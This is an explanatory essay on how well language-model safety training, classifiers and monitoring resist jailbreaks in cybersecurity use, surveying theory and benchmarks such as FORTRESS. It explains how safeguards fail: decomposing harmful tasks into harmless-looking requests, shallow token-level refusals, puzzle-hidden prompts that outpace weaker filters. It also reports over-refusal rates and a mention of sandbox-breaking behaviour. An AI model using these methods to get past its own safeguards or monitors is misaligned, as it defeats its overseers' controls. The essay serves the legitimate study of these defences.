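# Whether safety training for language models holds up under adversarial use in security tasks

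## What safety training is and why security work strains it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer these models to the public as assistants. Current models also write and run software and find flaws in other people's programs, and the strongest can turn those flaws into working attacks. Developers therefore train their models to decline requests that would help someone do harm. This is awkward in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers need many of the same answers.

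How well a model's safeguards resist people who try to defeat them is largely measured in rates and hours of testing. Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which safeguard they measure. Public argument about "guardrails" tends to conflate the model's trained behavior with the several systems that the developer has built around it.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists the sources of training text as public web pages, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. Text about software includes text about how to attack it, and a model that has only been pretrained will continue a malware tutorial just as it would continue a recipe. In the second stage, post-training, the developer turns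 the model into an assistant. Anthropic aims to make the assistant behave in line with a "constitution", a document that sets out the values the company wants its models to have.

Safety training changes the model's own behaviour so that it declines harmful requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice. The developer writes a detailed policy, then trains the model to refuse or flag malicious requests, using human and machine-generated data derived from that policy. Some of the data are worked examples, each pairing a request with the reply the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that reply more probable. Other data are preference ratings. The model produces two replies to one request, a person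 or another model marks the better one, and training adjusts the parameters to favour replies of that kind. Anthropic uses crowd workers to choose the better replies and to attack the model to find its weaknesses.

The written policy can also enter more directly. OpenAI trains its models to reason at length before they answer. It does this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that score well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this reasoning lets the models follow specific policies and better resist attempts to bypass them. For Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also used automated attackers to generate training data, and trained the model to be more conservative about what it helps with when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk.

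Safety training teaches a model how to respond through examples, and doesn't give it a list of forbidden topics to look up. When a request is unlike anything in its training data, the model has to generalise from those examples, and may do so well or badly. The knowledge it has been trained to withhold is still in its parameters. A refusal comes from the model itself, while a block comes from a separate system that stops the answer, though the two can look alike to the user.

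### The layers around the model

"Safeguards" are all the measures against misuse, including safety training. The most important of the others is the classifier, a separate automated system that reads a conversation or the model's internal activity and blocks what looks harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that check both the user's requests and the model's output. With its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read internal activity (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

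Fallback means passing a blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses it for Fable 5. When the model's classifiers fire, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Access rules set who may use which model and with which safeguards. Monitoring happens afterwards, on stored records. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, limit or suspend users it suspects of violations.

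Fable 5 shows how much these outer layers can matter. It has the same parameters as Mythos 5, but Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone and reserved Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted partners. Mythos 5 was the most capable model on cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated by June 2026, while the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the offensive tasks in Anthropic's launch tests. Since the parameters are identical, safety training cannot explain the difference. Fallback also makes Fable 5's scores on security benchmarks harder to interpret, because they are about the same as Opus 4.8's only because Opus 4.8 is answering.

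In an earlier Anthropic experiment, jailbreaks, meaning ways of using a model that get past its safeguards, succeeded 86 percent of the time against a model protected only by its safety training. Adding the first generation of what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers cut the rate to 4.4 percent. Quoting the 4.4 percent as a result for safety training alone would therefore understate the jailbreak success rate by a factor of about twenty. Anthropic illustrates the classifiers' rules with chemistry, so neither figure is a forecast for security work.

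OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluations on the bare model and states in its system card that they measure "one layer of robustness" in a larger stack. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence of a large improvement in training. The comparison may favor Astra somewhat, because OpenAI had attacker models write its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which were therefore bound to score badly. About one request in twelve still got through this layer.

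Users can also remove these layers of protection if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its parameters. A person who runs such a model on their own machines does not have to run a classifier alongside it. Safety training is then the only safeguard left, and the same person can remove it with further training.

### Why security requests are hard to sort

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Anyone who wants to repair or exploit it must first find it. Linder and colleagues give the example of a request to scan a private codebase for a standard list of common web flaws. The same wording could come from an owner doing routine testing or an attacker starting a breach. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer could help either an attacker or a defender.

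The difficulty remains as requests become more plainly offensive. Linder and colleagues grade requests by how much of an attack the reply would carry out. A scan for syntax errors contributes nothing, and a scan for security flaws contributes a little. If the model also writes an exploit, code that uses a flaw to break in, it has done the main technical work. If it then finds live targets and runs the exploit against them, it has done nearly everything. Yet penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, routinely need exploits.

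Knowing who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed would settle most cases, but text seldom shows either. A user can falsely claim to be authorised in one sentence. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for exactly the same actions, which amounted to collecting files likely to hold passwords from a company's cloud storage and then clearing the logs. Only the introductory wording differed, yet all three models refused one version and complied with the other. A single pair chosen as an illustration can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that refusals can depend on the part of a request that an attacker can most easily rewrite.

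Linder and colleagues conclude that a refusal policy should look at technical substance and leave stated intent aside. They propose rating each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the reply would perform;
- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much expertise the reply shows;
- how much it would help a defender;
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

The ratings can distinguish between requests that look alike. One user might ask how to make software load automatically on a Windows computer, and another how to do it on a Cisco network device. Both requests fall under the same heading in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The experts who produced the ratings judged the Windows request low-risk and quite common, and the Cisco request riskier, uncommon and a job for a specialist.

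The scheme has two weaknesses, both acknowledged in the paper. Experienced professionals sometimes rate the same request differently. More seriously, the scheme judges each request alone, so an attacker can divide an operation into small requests that each look harmless. Agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps and uses tools, offer many opportunities to do this because even a legitimate task involves a long series of small actions.

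### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic sorts by content too, then tries to supply the missing context by other means. Shortly after Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic described the four categories of cyber use that it trains its classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
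| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; analysing logs after an incident | Allow, apart from errors |

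Anthropic prohibits activities that it judges to be far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Some of these prohibitions are contestable, as Anthropic admits. Defenders regularly practise techniques for evading detection, for instance, but the company prohibits help with them because real attackers use them so often. It treats taking malware apart to understand it as benign, but prohibits debugging it.

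Vulnerability finding counted as low-risk when other widely available models or tools could find the same flaw, and as high-risk when they could not. This distinction rests on capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and models already available. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell just before then would have given the attacker something nobody else had. The same output would give an attacker no advantage today, because scanners detect the flaw. Capability gain is a sensible criterion but hard to apply as a rule, because the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, and a classifier given only the request cannot predict how obscure a flaw the search will find.

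Anthropic has since changed some of its restrictions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced a successor that is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though safeguards still redirect penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs to weaker models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the next version, Fable 5.2, keeps the blocks on penetration testing and exploits.

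Professionals who need the blocked activities can apply for trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals with a government identity document can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Penetration testing requires the second tier, which is open only to organisations, and in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The third tier is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. All three tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. The programme establishes authorisation through paperwork that a reviewer can check, rather than through claims that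 anyone can type into a conversation, but it doesn't help defenders who have not applied.

### The safety margin and its price

A classifier flags some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones, and its designers can reduce either kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and these requests make up the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through, but a request has to look more clearly innocent to pass. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

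This hinders legitimate users, and an example with invented figures suggests why it affects so many of them. If 100 of 100,000 security requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful ones while wrongly blocking 5 percent of the rest, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. About 98 percent of its blocks are therefore mistakes, although the classifier is good by most standards. Anthropic's usage policy accordingly says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

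Anthropic has published only partial figures. At launch, the company said that Fable 5's safeguards for all topics together fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A classifier that it added before the July return stopped one reported jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later told users of its programming tool to expect about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and in early tests of Fable 5.2 cyber blocks fell by about another 60 percent. The two reductions can't be combined into one total, because the second covers a wider set of products than the first. Part of the first drop also came from a rule change that permitted vulnerability finding, and that part isn't evidence that the classifier got better at distinguishing legitimate users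 from attackers. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1.

The margin also means that someone who gets just past the edge of the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless to begin with, so a jailbreak can technically succeed and yield nothing useful. Anthropic argued that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 was minor in this sense. The distinction between minor and serious jailbreaks is sound, but Anthropic both sets the margin and judges how serious the breaches are.

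### Jailbreaks and the two ways to fail

Jailbreaks that do reach harmful material differ mainly in breadth. A task-specific jailbreak works for one harmful task, so an attacker who wants something else has to start again. A universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful tasks in a domain. Anthropic defines it more strongly, as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user deal with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". Breadth matters in security because an intrusion has stages: surveying the target, finding a way in, and moving from one machine to the next. An attacker whose jailbreak works for only one stage must handle the others some other way.

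Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which testers make organised attempts to defeat a model's safeguards so that the developer can find and fix weaknesses. The testers may be employees, outside firms, members of the public working for a reward, or other AI models. The result depends heavily on how many times they try. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent for a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since testers learn from their failures and some attacks will never work however often they are repeated. Still, a success rate per attempt is of little use without the number of attempts. OpenAI allows for this in one of its tests, where the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a given budget.

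Safeguards in this field can fail by helping an attacker or by refusing a defender. Testers measure the first failure as the share of harmful requests, or of jailbreak attempts, that end in harmful assistance. They measure the second, called over-refusal, as the share of legitimate requests that are refused or blocked. A model can bring the first rate to zero by refusing every request, or the second by answering every request. OpenAI plots the two rates against each other for Astra, across all topics, and reports that Astra does better than its predecessors on both.

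Neither rate measures how much a given failure matters. Linder and colleagues point out that the benefits of helping defenders accumulate across many ordinary users, while a small fraction of attacks, mostly by capable people, causes a disproportionate share of the harm. A hundred answers that any search engine could supply may do less damage than one working exploit for an unpatched flaw. Failures on the defensive side vary just as much. A programmer whose debugging question goes to Opus 4.8 loses little, but a hospital's security team with an intruder in the network may have no time to rephrase its request.

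## Theoretical reasons why trained refusals can fail

Models learn to refuse from examples, and several groups of researchers have argued that more and better examples won't close every gap. Some of their arguments explain how training goes wrong, and experiments can support or undermine these explanations. Others are theorems, which apply to real models only as far as their assumptions hold. Little of this work deals specifically with security tasks.

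### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for the jailbreaks that spread soon after ChatGPT's release. One is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when refusing a harmful request would mean continuing the text implausibly or disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The model may then comply, depending on how strongly training has reinforced each aim.

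The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more text, and more kinds of it, than safety training does, so the model acquires abilities in areas where its training data contained no refusals. It may answer a harmful request in one of those areas competently because its refusals did not generalise as far as its abilities.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new jailbreaks and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in spring 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 percent of the harmful prompts, including all 32 that came from the developers' own red-teaming. A control experiment is better evidence than the success rate, which could have many explanations. When the team inverted instructions that had created a conflict between objectives, GPT-4 gave no restricted answer to any prompt in the set. The team counted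 any on-topic answer as a success regardless of quality, so the rates may overstate how much help an attacker would have got.

Wei and colleagues argued that these failures may be inherent in this way of training. They said larger models would not solve the problem, because the training objectives conflict at any size and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they guard. The argument is convincing that size alone won't help. But developers have also changed the training, and Astra's gain over its predecessor on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests suggests that better training can narrow the gap considerably.

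The two explanations have lasted, but the question remains unsettled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes of safeguard failures as insufficiently understood and treats the pair as a prominent hypothesis that needs refinement. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for mismatched generalisation. Both explanations fit security work well. A dual-use request puts helpfulness and safety in conflict even if nobody designed it to, and a long agentic task can lead a model into situations unlike anything in its refusal examples.

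### Refusals a few words deep

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a specific weakness in the models they studied: safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of the reply.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compares versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with and without safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of them. When its replies were forced to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to as little as 2.1 percent, even though the model had never been trained to refuse. It had learned in pretraining that text opening with an apology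 and a "cannot" usually goes on to decline. Safety training could therefore achieve a nearly perfect score by teaching the opening phrase and little else. The safety-trained Llama began 96 percent of its replies with one of two stock phrases.

To see how deep the training went, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful replies and compared the two versions of each model at every position *k*:

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

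Here *x* is the request, *y_<k* is the harmful reply before position *k*, and each π gives one version's probabilities for the next token. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Accordingly, a safety-trained model was more likely to continue a harmful reply when more of it was already written, with the rate rising from almost never to more than half the time.

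Ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply because it rarely covers harmful replies already under way. People who write example replies do not start by helping and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only replies the model itself produces, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes the later part of a harmful reply. The focus on the first few tokens may also explain why further training removes refusals so quickly. Six steps of training on harmful examples raised the safety-trained Llama's share of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

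As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tested training on artificial examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This extended the effect of training to tokens later in the reply and often improved resistance to some common attacks. They also found that limiting how far later training could shift the first tokens made refusals harder to remove.

Shallow refusals seem to be a correctable defect of particular training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard form of preference training with a staged one on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the standard method's effect had usually faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity, if read at the right place, marks a harmful reply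 more clearly as the reply goes on. A separate detector could use that signal even when the model keeps writing. It is unclear how far the 2024 measurements apply to current models that reason at length before they answer, since the first words of their answers follow a long stretch of other text.

### Rare behaviour and the power of a prompt

Deeper training makes harmful replies less probable. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether low probability is enough. For any given kind of behaviour, they score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they describe the model's output as a mixture of two components:

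P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the share of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero;
- the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt;
- the components stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence drawn from P₋ is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale.

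Then for any ε > 0, some prompt of at most (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof works like updating odds. The odds in favour of the bad component start at α to 1 − α, and each sentence typical of that component multiplies them by roughly e^β, so enough such sentences will make it dominate for any α above zero. Suppose log 1/α is 20 and β is 10, both within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. The bad component then starts with a share of about two in a billion, yet with ε at 0.1 the bound is only 2.4 sentences. Training that made the component another million times rarer would raise the bound by 1.4 sentences.

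Extensions of the theorem cover a model that starts with protective instructions from its developer, and one that generates several replies and returns the best behaved. With either precaution, an attacker needs a longer prompt but can still succeed. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences of prompting, close to the predicted length. The team also saw signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs, but they left this as a conjecture.

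It is unclear how well real models fit the theorem's assumptions. Anyone can divide a model's output into a better and a worse part, but the theorem also requires the worse part to stay bad under every prompt and distinguishable from the better part at every length, which is a much stronger assumption. If the difference fades as the text grows, the required prompt gets longer. The theorem also covers only the next sentence. The experiments tested disagreeable remarks and opinions about immigration, which take no skill to produce, whereas writing a working exploit does. The proof builds its prompt from the worse part, which nobody can extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues had to train a separate model as a stand-in.

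The theorem does not cover a classifier that blocks the model's reply afterwards. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concerns another question outside the theorem, namely the best result that any training method could reach for a given model and a given measure of good behaviour. With an answer, developers would know how much improvement is still possible, but the answer would not bound what a determined attacker can find.

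### Judging outputs one at a time

A filter might catch harmful output that a model fails to refuse. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined filters that judge a text by its meaning. For text that is computer code, they cite Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour falls in a forbidden class. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but point to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the difficulty is real.

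Even where Rice's theorem fully applies, it rules out only a filter that never misses a malicious program and never blocks a harmless one. A filter can still catch every malicious program if it also blocks the harmless ones it cannot verify. Anthropic makes the same tradeoff with its safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result for texts of limited length. Suppose that a model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule, and that the filter checks only the result, with no information about which rules the user can reverse. Any permitted text could then be a rewritten version of a forbidden one, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing. This conclusion follows only because the filter has to account for every conceivable rewriting. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result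 does not cover a filter that also checks the request, since it has more information. Anthropic now builds filters of this sort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that evaluates each reply in the context of the whole conversation.

The argument about combining outputs is harder to rebut. Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful whole as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each *e* is a permissible output and *S* is the plan for combining them. If a user obtains the parts in separate conversations, the filter processes each part without the others or *S*. It can classify every part correctly and still let the user assemble the whole, so a more accurate filter of the same kind would do no better. Software is especially vulnerable to this because programmers deliberately build it from general-purpose parts.

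The attacker must know the plan and which parts to request. For example, getting single letters from a model doesn't help an attacker produce a harmful text, because anyone who could put them in the right order would already have the text. The attacker may gain a lot if the parts are hard to make. If the plan is the hard part, the attacker must already be an expert, though this is less reassuring as models get better at planning.

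Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic is one such measure, but it works only if the company can tell which requests belong together.

### Filters weaker than the model

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, since a large filter would add cost and delay. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker could in principle exploit this difference. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. In the best-known version, the solver must compute r^(2^t) mod n, where *n* is the product of two large primes. The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because they know the primes, but as far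 as cryptographers know, everyone else has to perform *t* squarings one after another.

One theorem about prompt filters applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, then there is a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Each harmful prompt contains a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. A related theorem gives a similar result for output filters, including those that use more computation than the model, when working out how harmful an output is would take far longer than either the model or the filter has.

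The proof shows only that "there is a model" for which the result holds. Ball and colleagues constructed this model to look for hidden puzzles and act on their contents, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body filtering models it cannot inspect needs a filter that works for all of them. That is a fair point about regulators, but a developer has an easier task because it only needs to protect a model it trained itself.

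The theorem therefore does not show that any particular commercial system has such a gap, and the title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result. The theorem also requires a difference in speed that Ball and colleagues usually express as *t* against t^ε, with ε below 1, so it does not clearly cover a filter that needs, for example, a tenth of the model's computing time.

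The conference version adds experiments with two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34 percent of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, and ShieldGemma let through 79 percent. These are poor results for the filters, but they have little bearing on the theorem because nobody had designed the prompts to exceed a filter's computing power. In another test, the team used prompts designed to do this, and Llama Guard 2 missed between 66 and 88 percent of them, so the mechanism can work against weak filters in practice.

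Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model itself uses. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic includes linear probes, simple detectors that read the model's internal activity. They need less additional computation because they reuse some of what the model has already done. If the model's internal activity already represents the meaning of a disguised request, a probe may detect it without repeating that computation. The probes take the system outside the theorem's assumptions, but that doesn't prove it secure. Glukhov and colleagues had already warned that guarantees for methods of this kind would be hard to establish.

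### From existence to cost

A failure can exist without anyone ever finding it. None of these theorems shows how much work it takes to find one, and none includes a monitor that might detect the search. Wolf and colleagues derived a bound on the length of a prompt, but even a short prompt can be hard to find.

The theorems also leave out how a jailbreak affects the quality of the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may find the model too impaired to be much use. But the difference between the two scores suggests attackers could find techniques that do less damage.

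Developers defend their safeguards on the grounds that they make attacks take more effort. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic conceded that "no classifier is perfect". It aimed to make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, detect any that people found, and strengthen the classifiers against them within days to weeks. Monitoring stored records supports this approach. Because no user is waiting for the result, a monitor can use more computation than a live classifier, which partly addresses the problem of weak filters. However, monitoring cannot withdraw an answer that the user has already received.

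Mismatched generalisation also limits classifiers trained to block newly discovered attacks. Anthropic has a model generate many variants of such an attack and trains a classifier on them. The company found that this worked well against attacks of the same kind but less well against others.

Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in security work, and it covers much of what the theorems omit. Reviewers score a jailbreak on its capability gain, its breadth, the effort needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest grade regardless of the other three factors. Reviewers may raise a provisional grade but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because the jailbreak exploits something so fundamental to the model that a repair would take a long time.

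The argument that defenses can work by making attacks harder depends on how easily attackers can replace accounts and share jailbreaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker then succeeds before losing the account about 9 percent of the time. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 61 percent. Monitoring is therefore much more useful when accounts are hard to replace. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also protects a model only until someone shares it, because a novice may need only minutes to copy what took an expert weeks to find. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks partly for this reason, and watches public forums and black markets for unreported ones.

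Delay probably achieves less in security than against biological weapons, the field for which Anthropic first made this argument and the only one its 2025 classifiers initially covered. In Anthropic's account, models could contribute to such weapons mainly through repeated help over a long period, so a jailbreak that the company repairs within weeks is of limited use. Some intrusions are also slow, but a capable model may produce a working exploit in a single session. That exploit remains usable until the owners of the vulnerable software fix it, even if the model's developer repairs the classifier quickly.

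## Tests with fixed sets of requests

How often current models refuse has to be measured, because theorems about what an attacker could find do not give refusal rates. The easiest way is to write one set of requests, send it to every model and count the refusals. Developers publish such results with most major releases, and outside researchers maintain their own sets.

### How such a test works

The tester needs a grader and two sets of requests. The model should decline the requests in the harmful set and answer those in the harmless set, which cover similar subjects. The grader reads each reply, and the tester reports how often the model gave harmful help on the harmful set and how often it refused on the harmless set.

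Early graders were simple programs that searched the reply for words such as "sorry". They counted a reply as a refusal even if the model apologised and then did what the user wanted. Most testers now use a language model as the grader, which can grade such replies correctly but makes other mistakes.

Security researchers adopted fixed sets of requests early. Meta's CyberSecEval (2023) measured how readily models helped with attack techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and its second version added harmless requests that sound malicious. AgentHarm (2024) used tasks that require several steps and tools instead of single questions, and scored whether a jailbroken agent could still complete them. The models tested in those first studies are long out of date.

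### FORTRESS: 500 prompts and their harmless twins

Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built one of the more careful sets, *FORTRESS*. Most of the team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The public part has 500 adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Of these, 180 concern chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern crime and fraud. Experienced red-teamers wrote the prompts in March and April 2025 while probing several leading models, and another expert reviewed each prompt. Because a set written against one company's models would tend to make that company look worse, the red-teamers developed about a fifth of the prompts against each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest against other developers' models.

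FORTRESS leaves out offensive cyber operations, so it gives no rate for hacking, though it does cover related kinds of misuse. Knight and colleagues attribute their exclusions to the difficulty of setting objective risk thresholds for an automated grader and of separating harmful from legitimate use. The omission is some evidence of how hard it is to write a good fixed set of requests for security.

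Each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a request for an account of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, and the adversarial one is a request for an updated version in which the robbers defeat modern security systems. Each adversarial prompt also has a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply names specific chemical precursors for explosives. The questions are meant to identify help beyond what a person could easily get elsewhere, which is close to capability gain.

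Three models (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every rubric question, and the majority answer counts. A reply's risk score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the tested model's score is the average over all 500 prompts. A score of 14 can therefore mean that the model helped fully with one prompt in seven or a little with many.

Knight and colleagues tested 26 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. These eight cover the range:

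| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

Across all 26 models, the average risk score was 42.35 and the average over-refusal rate was 4.32 percent. Models that refused more harmless prompts generally gave less harmful help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score and the highest over-refusal rate. But the trade-off varied a lot between models. OpenAI's o1 came within eight points of Claude's risk score with about a quarter of its over-refusals, and Mixtral did worse than the smaller Llama on both measures. A developer therefore can't justify a high risk score simply by saying that a safer model would have been much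 less useful.

Newer models weren't reliably safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than 3.5 Sonnet but gave more harmful help, and GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o in most areas. Knight and colleagues also calculated that an attacker who picked the most compliant of the 26 models for each prompt would get a score of 89. The strictest model's refusals therefore protect very little if several models can supply the same harmful knowledge.

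I would put less weight on the finer breakdowns. o3's strong score of 3.57 on illegal weapons comes from only nine prompts. The harmless half of the set is also fairly easy to recognize as harmless. A history question about a famous robbery is easy to tell from a request to plan a new one, but an owner's request to scan a codebase can be word for word the same as an attacker's. A model could do well on these harmless prompts and still refuse a lot of legitimate security work.

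### Plain requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's standard tests use requests that clearly break its usage policy, without the elaborate wording of FORTRESS. For the June 2026 system card, the company tested its models in seven languages with harmful requests from 16 policy areas. Mythos 5, with no added safeguards, gave harmless replies to 97.09 percent of these requests, and Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback switched on, did so for 96.94 percent. On sensitive but legitimate requests from the same areas, Mythos 5 refused 0.03 percent and Fable 5 0.01 percent.

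The difference between the two harmless rates is smaller than the margin of error, so the classifiers had no measurable effect on this set. Yet the same classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks at launch. They probably made no measurable difference here because few of the requests fall in the areas they cover, mainly security, biology and chemistry. For the same reason, the over-refusal rate of 0.01 percent is a poor predictor of how often Fable 5 will refuse a security professional's legitimate requests.

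Adding a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before every conversation, had more effect than the classifiers. When Anthropic added the one from its consumer app, Fable 5's harmless rate rose to 98.51 percent and its over-refusal rate rose to 0.49 percent. The test no longer separates the five Claude models in the comparison very well. Without the system prompt, they all scored between 95.86 and 97.71 percent, and Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, though it is much less capable than Mythos 5.

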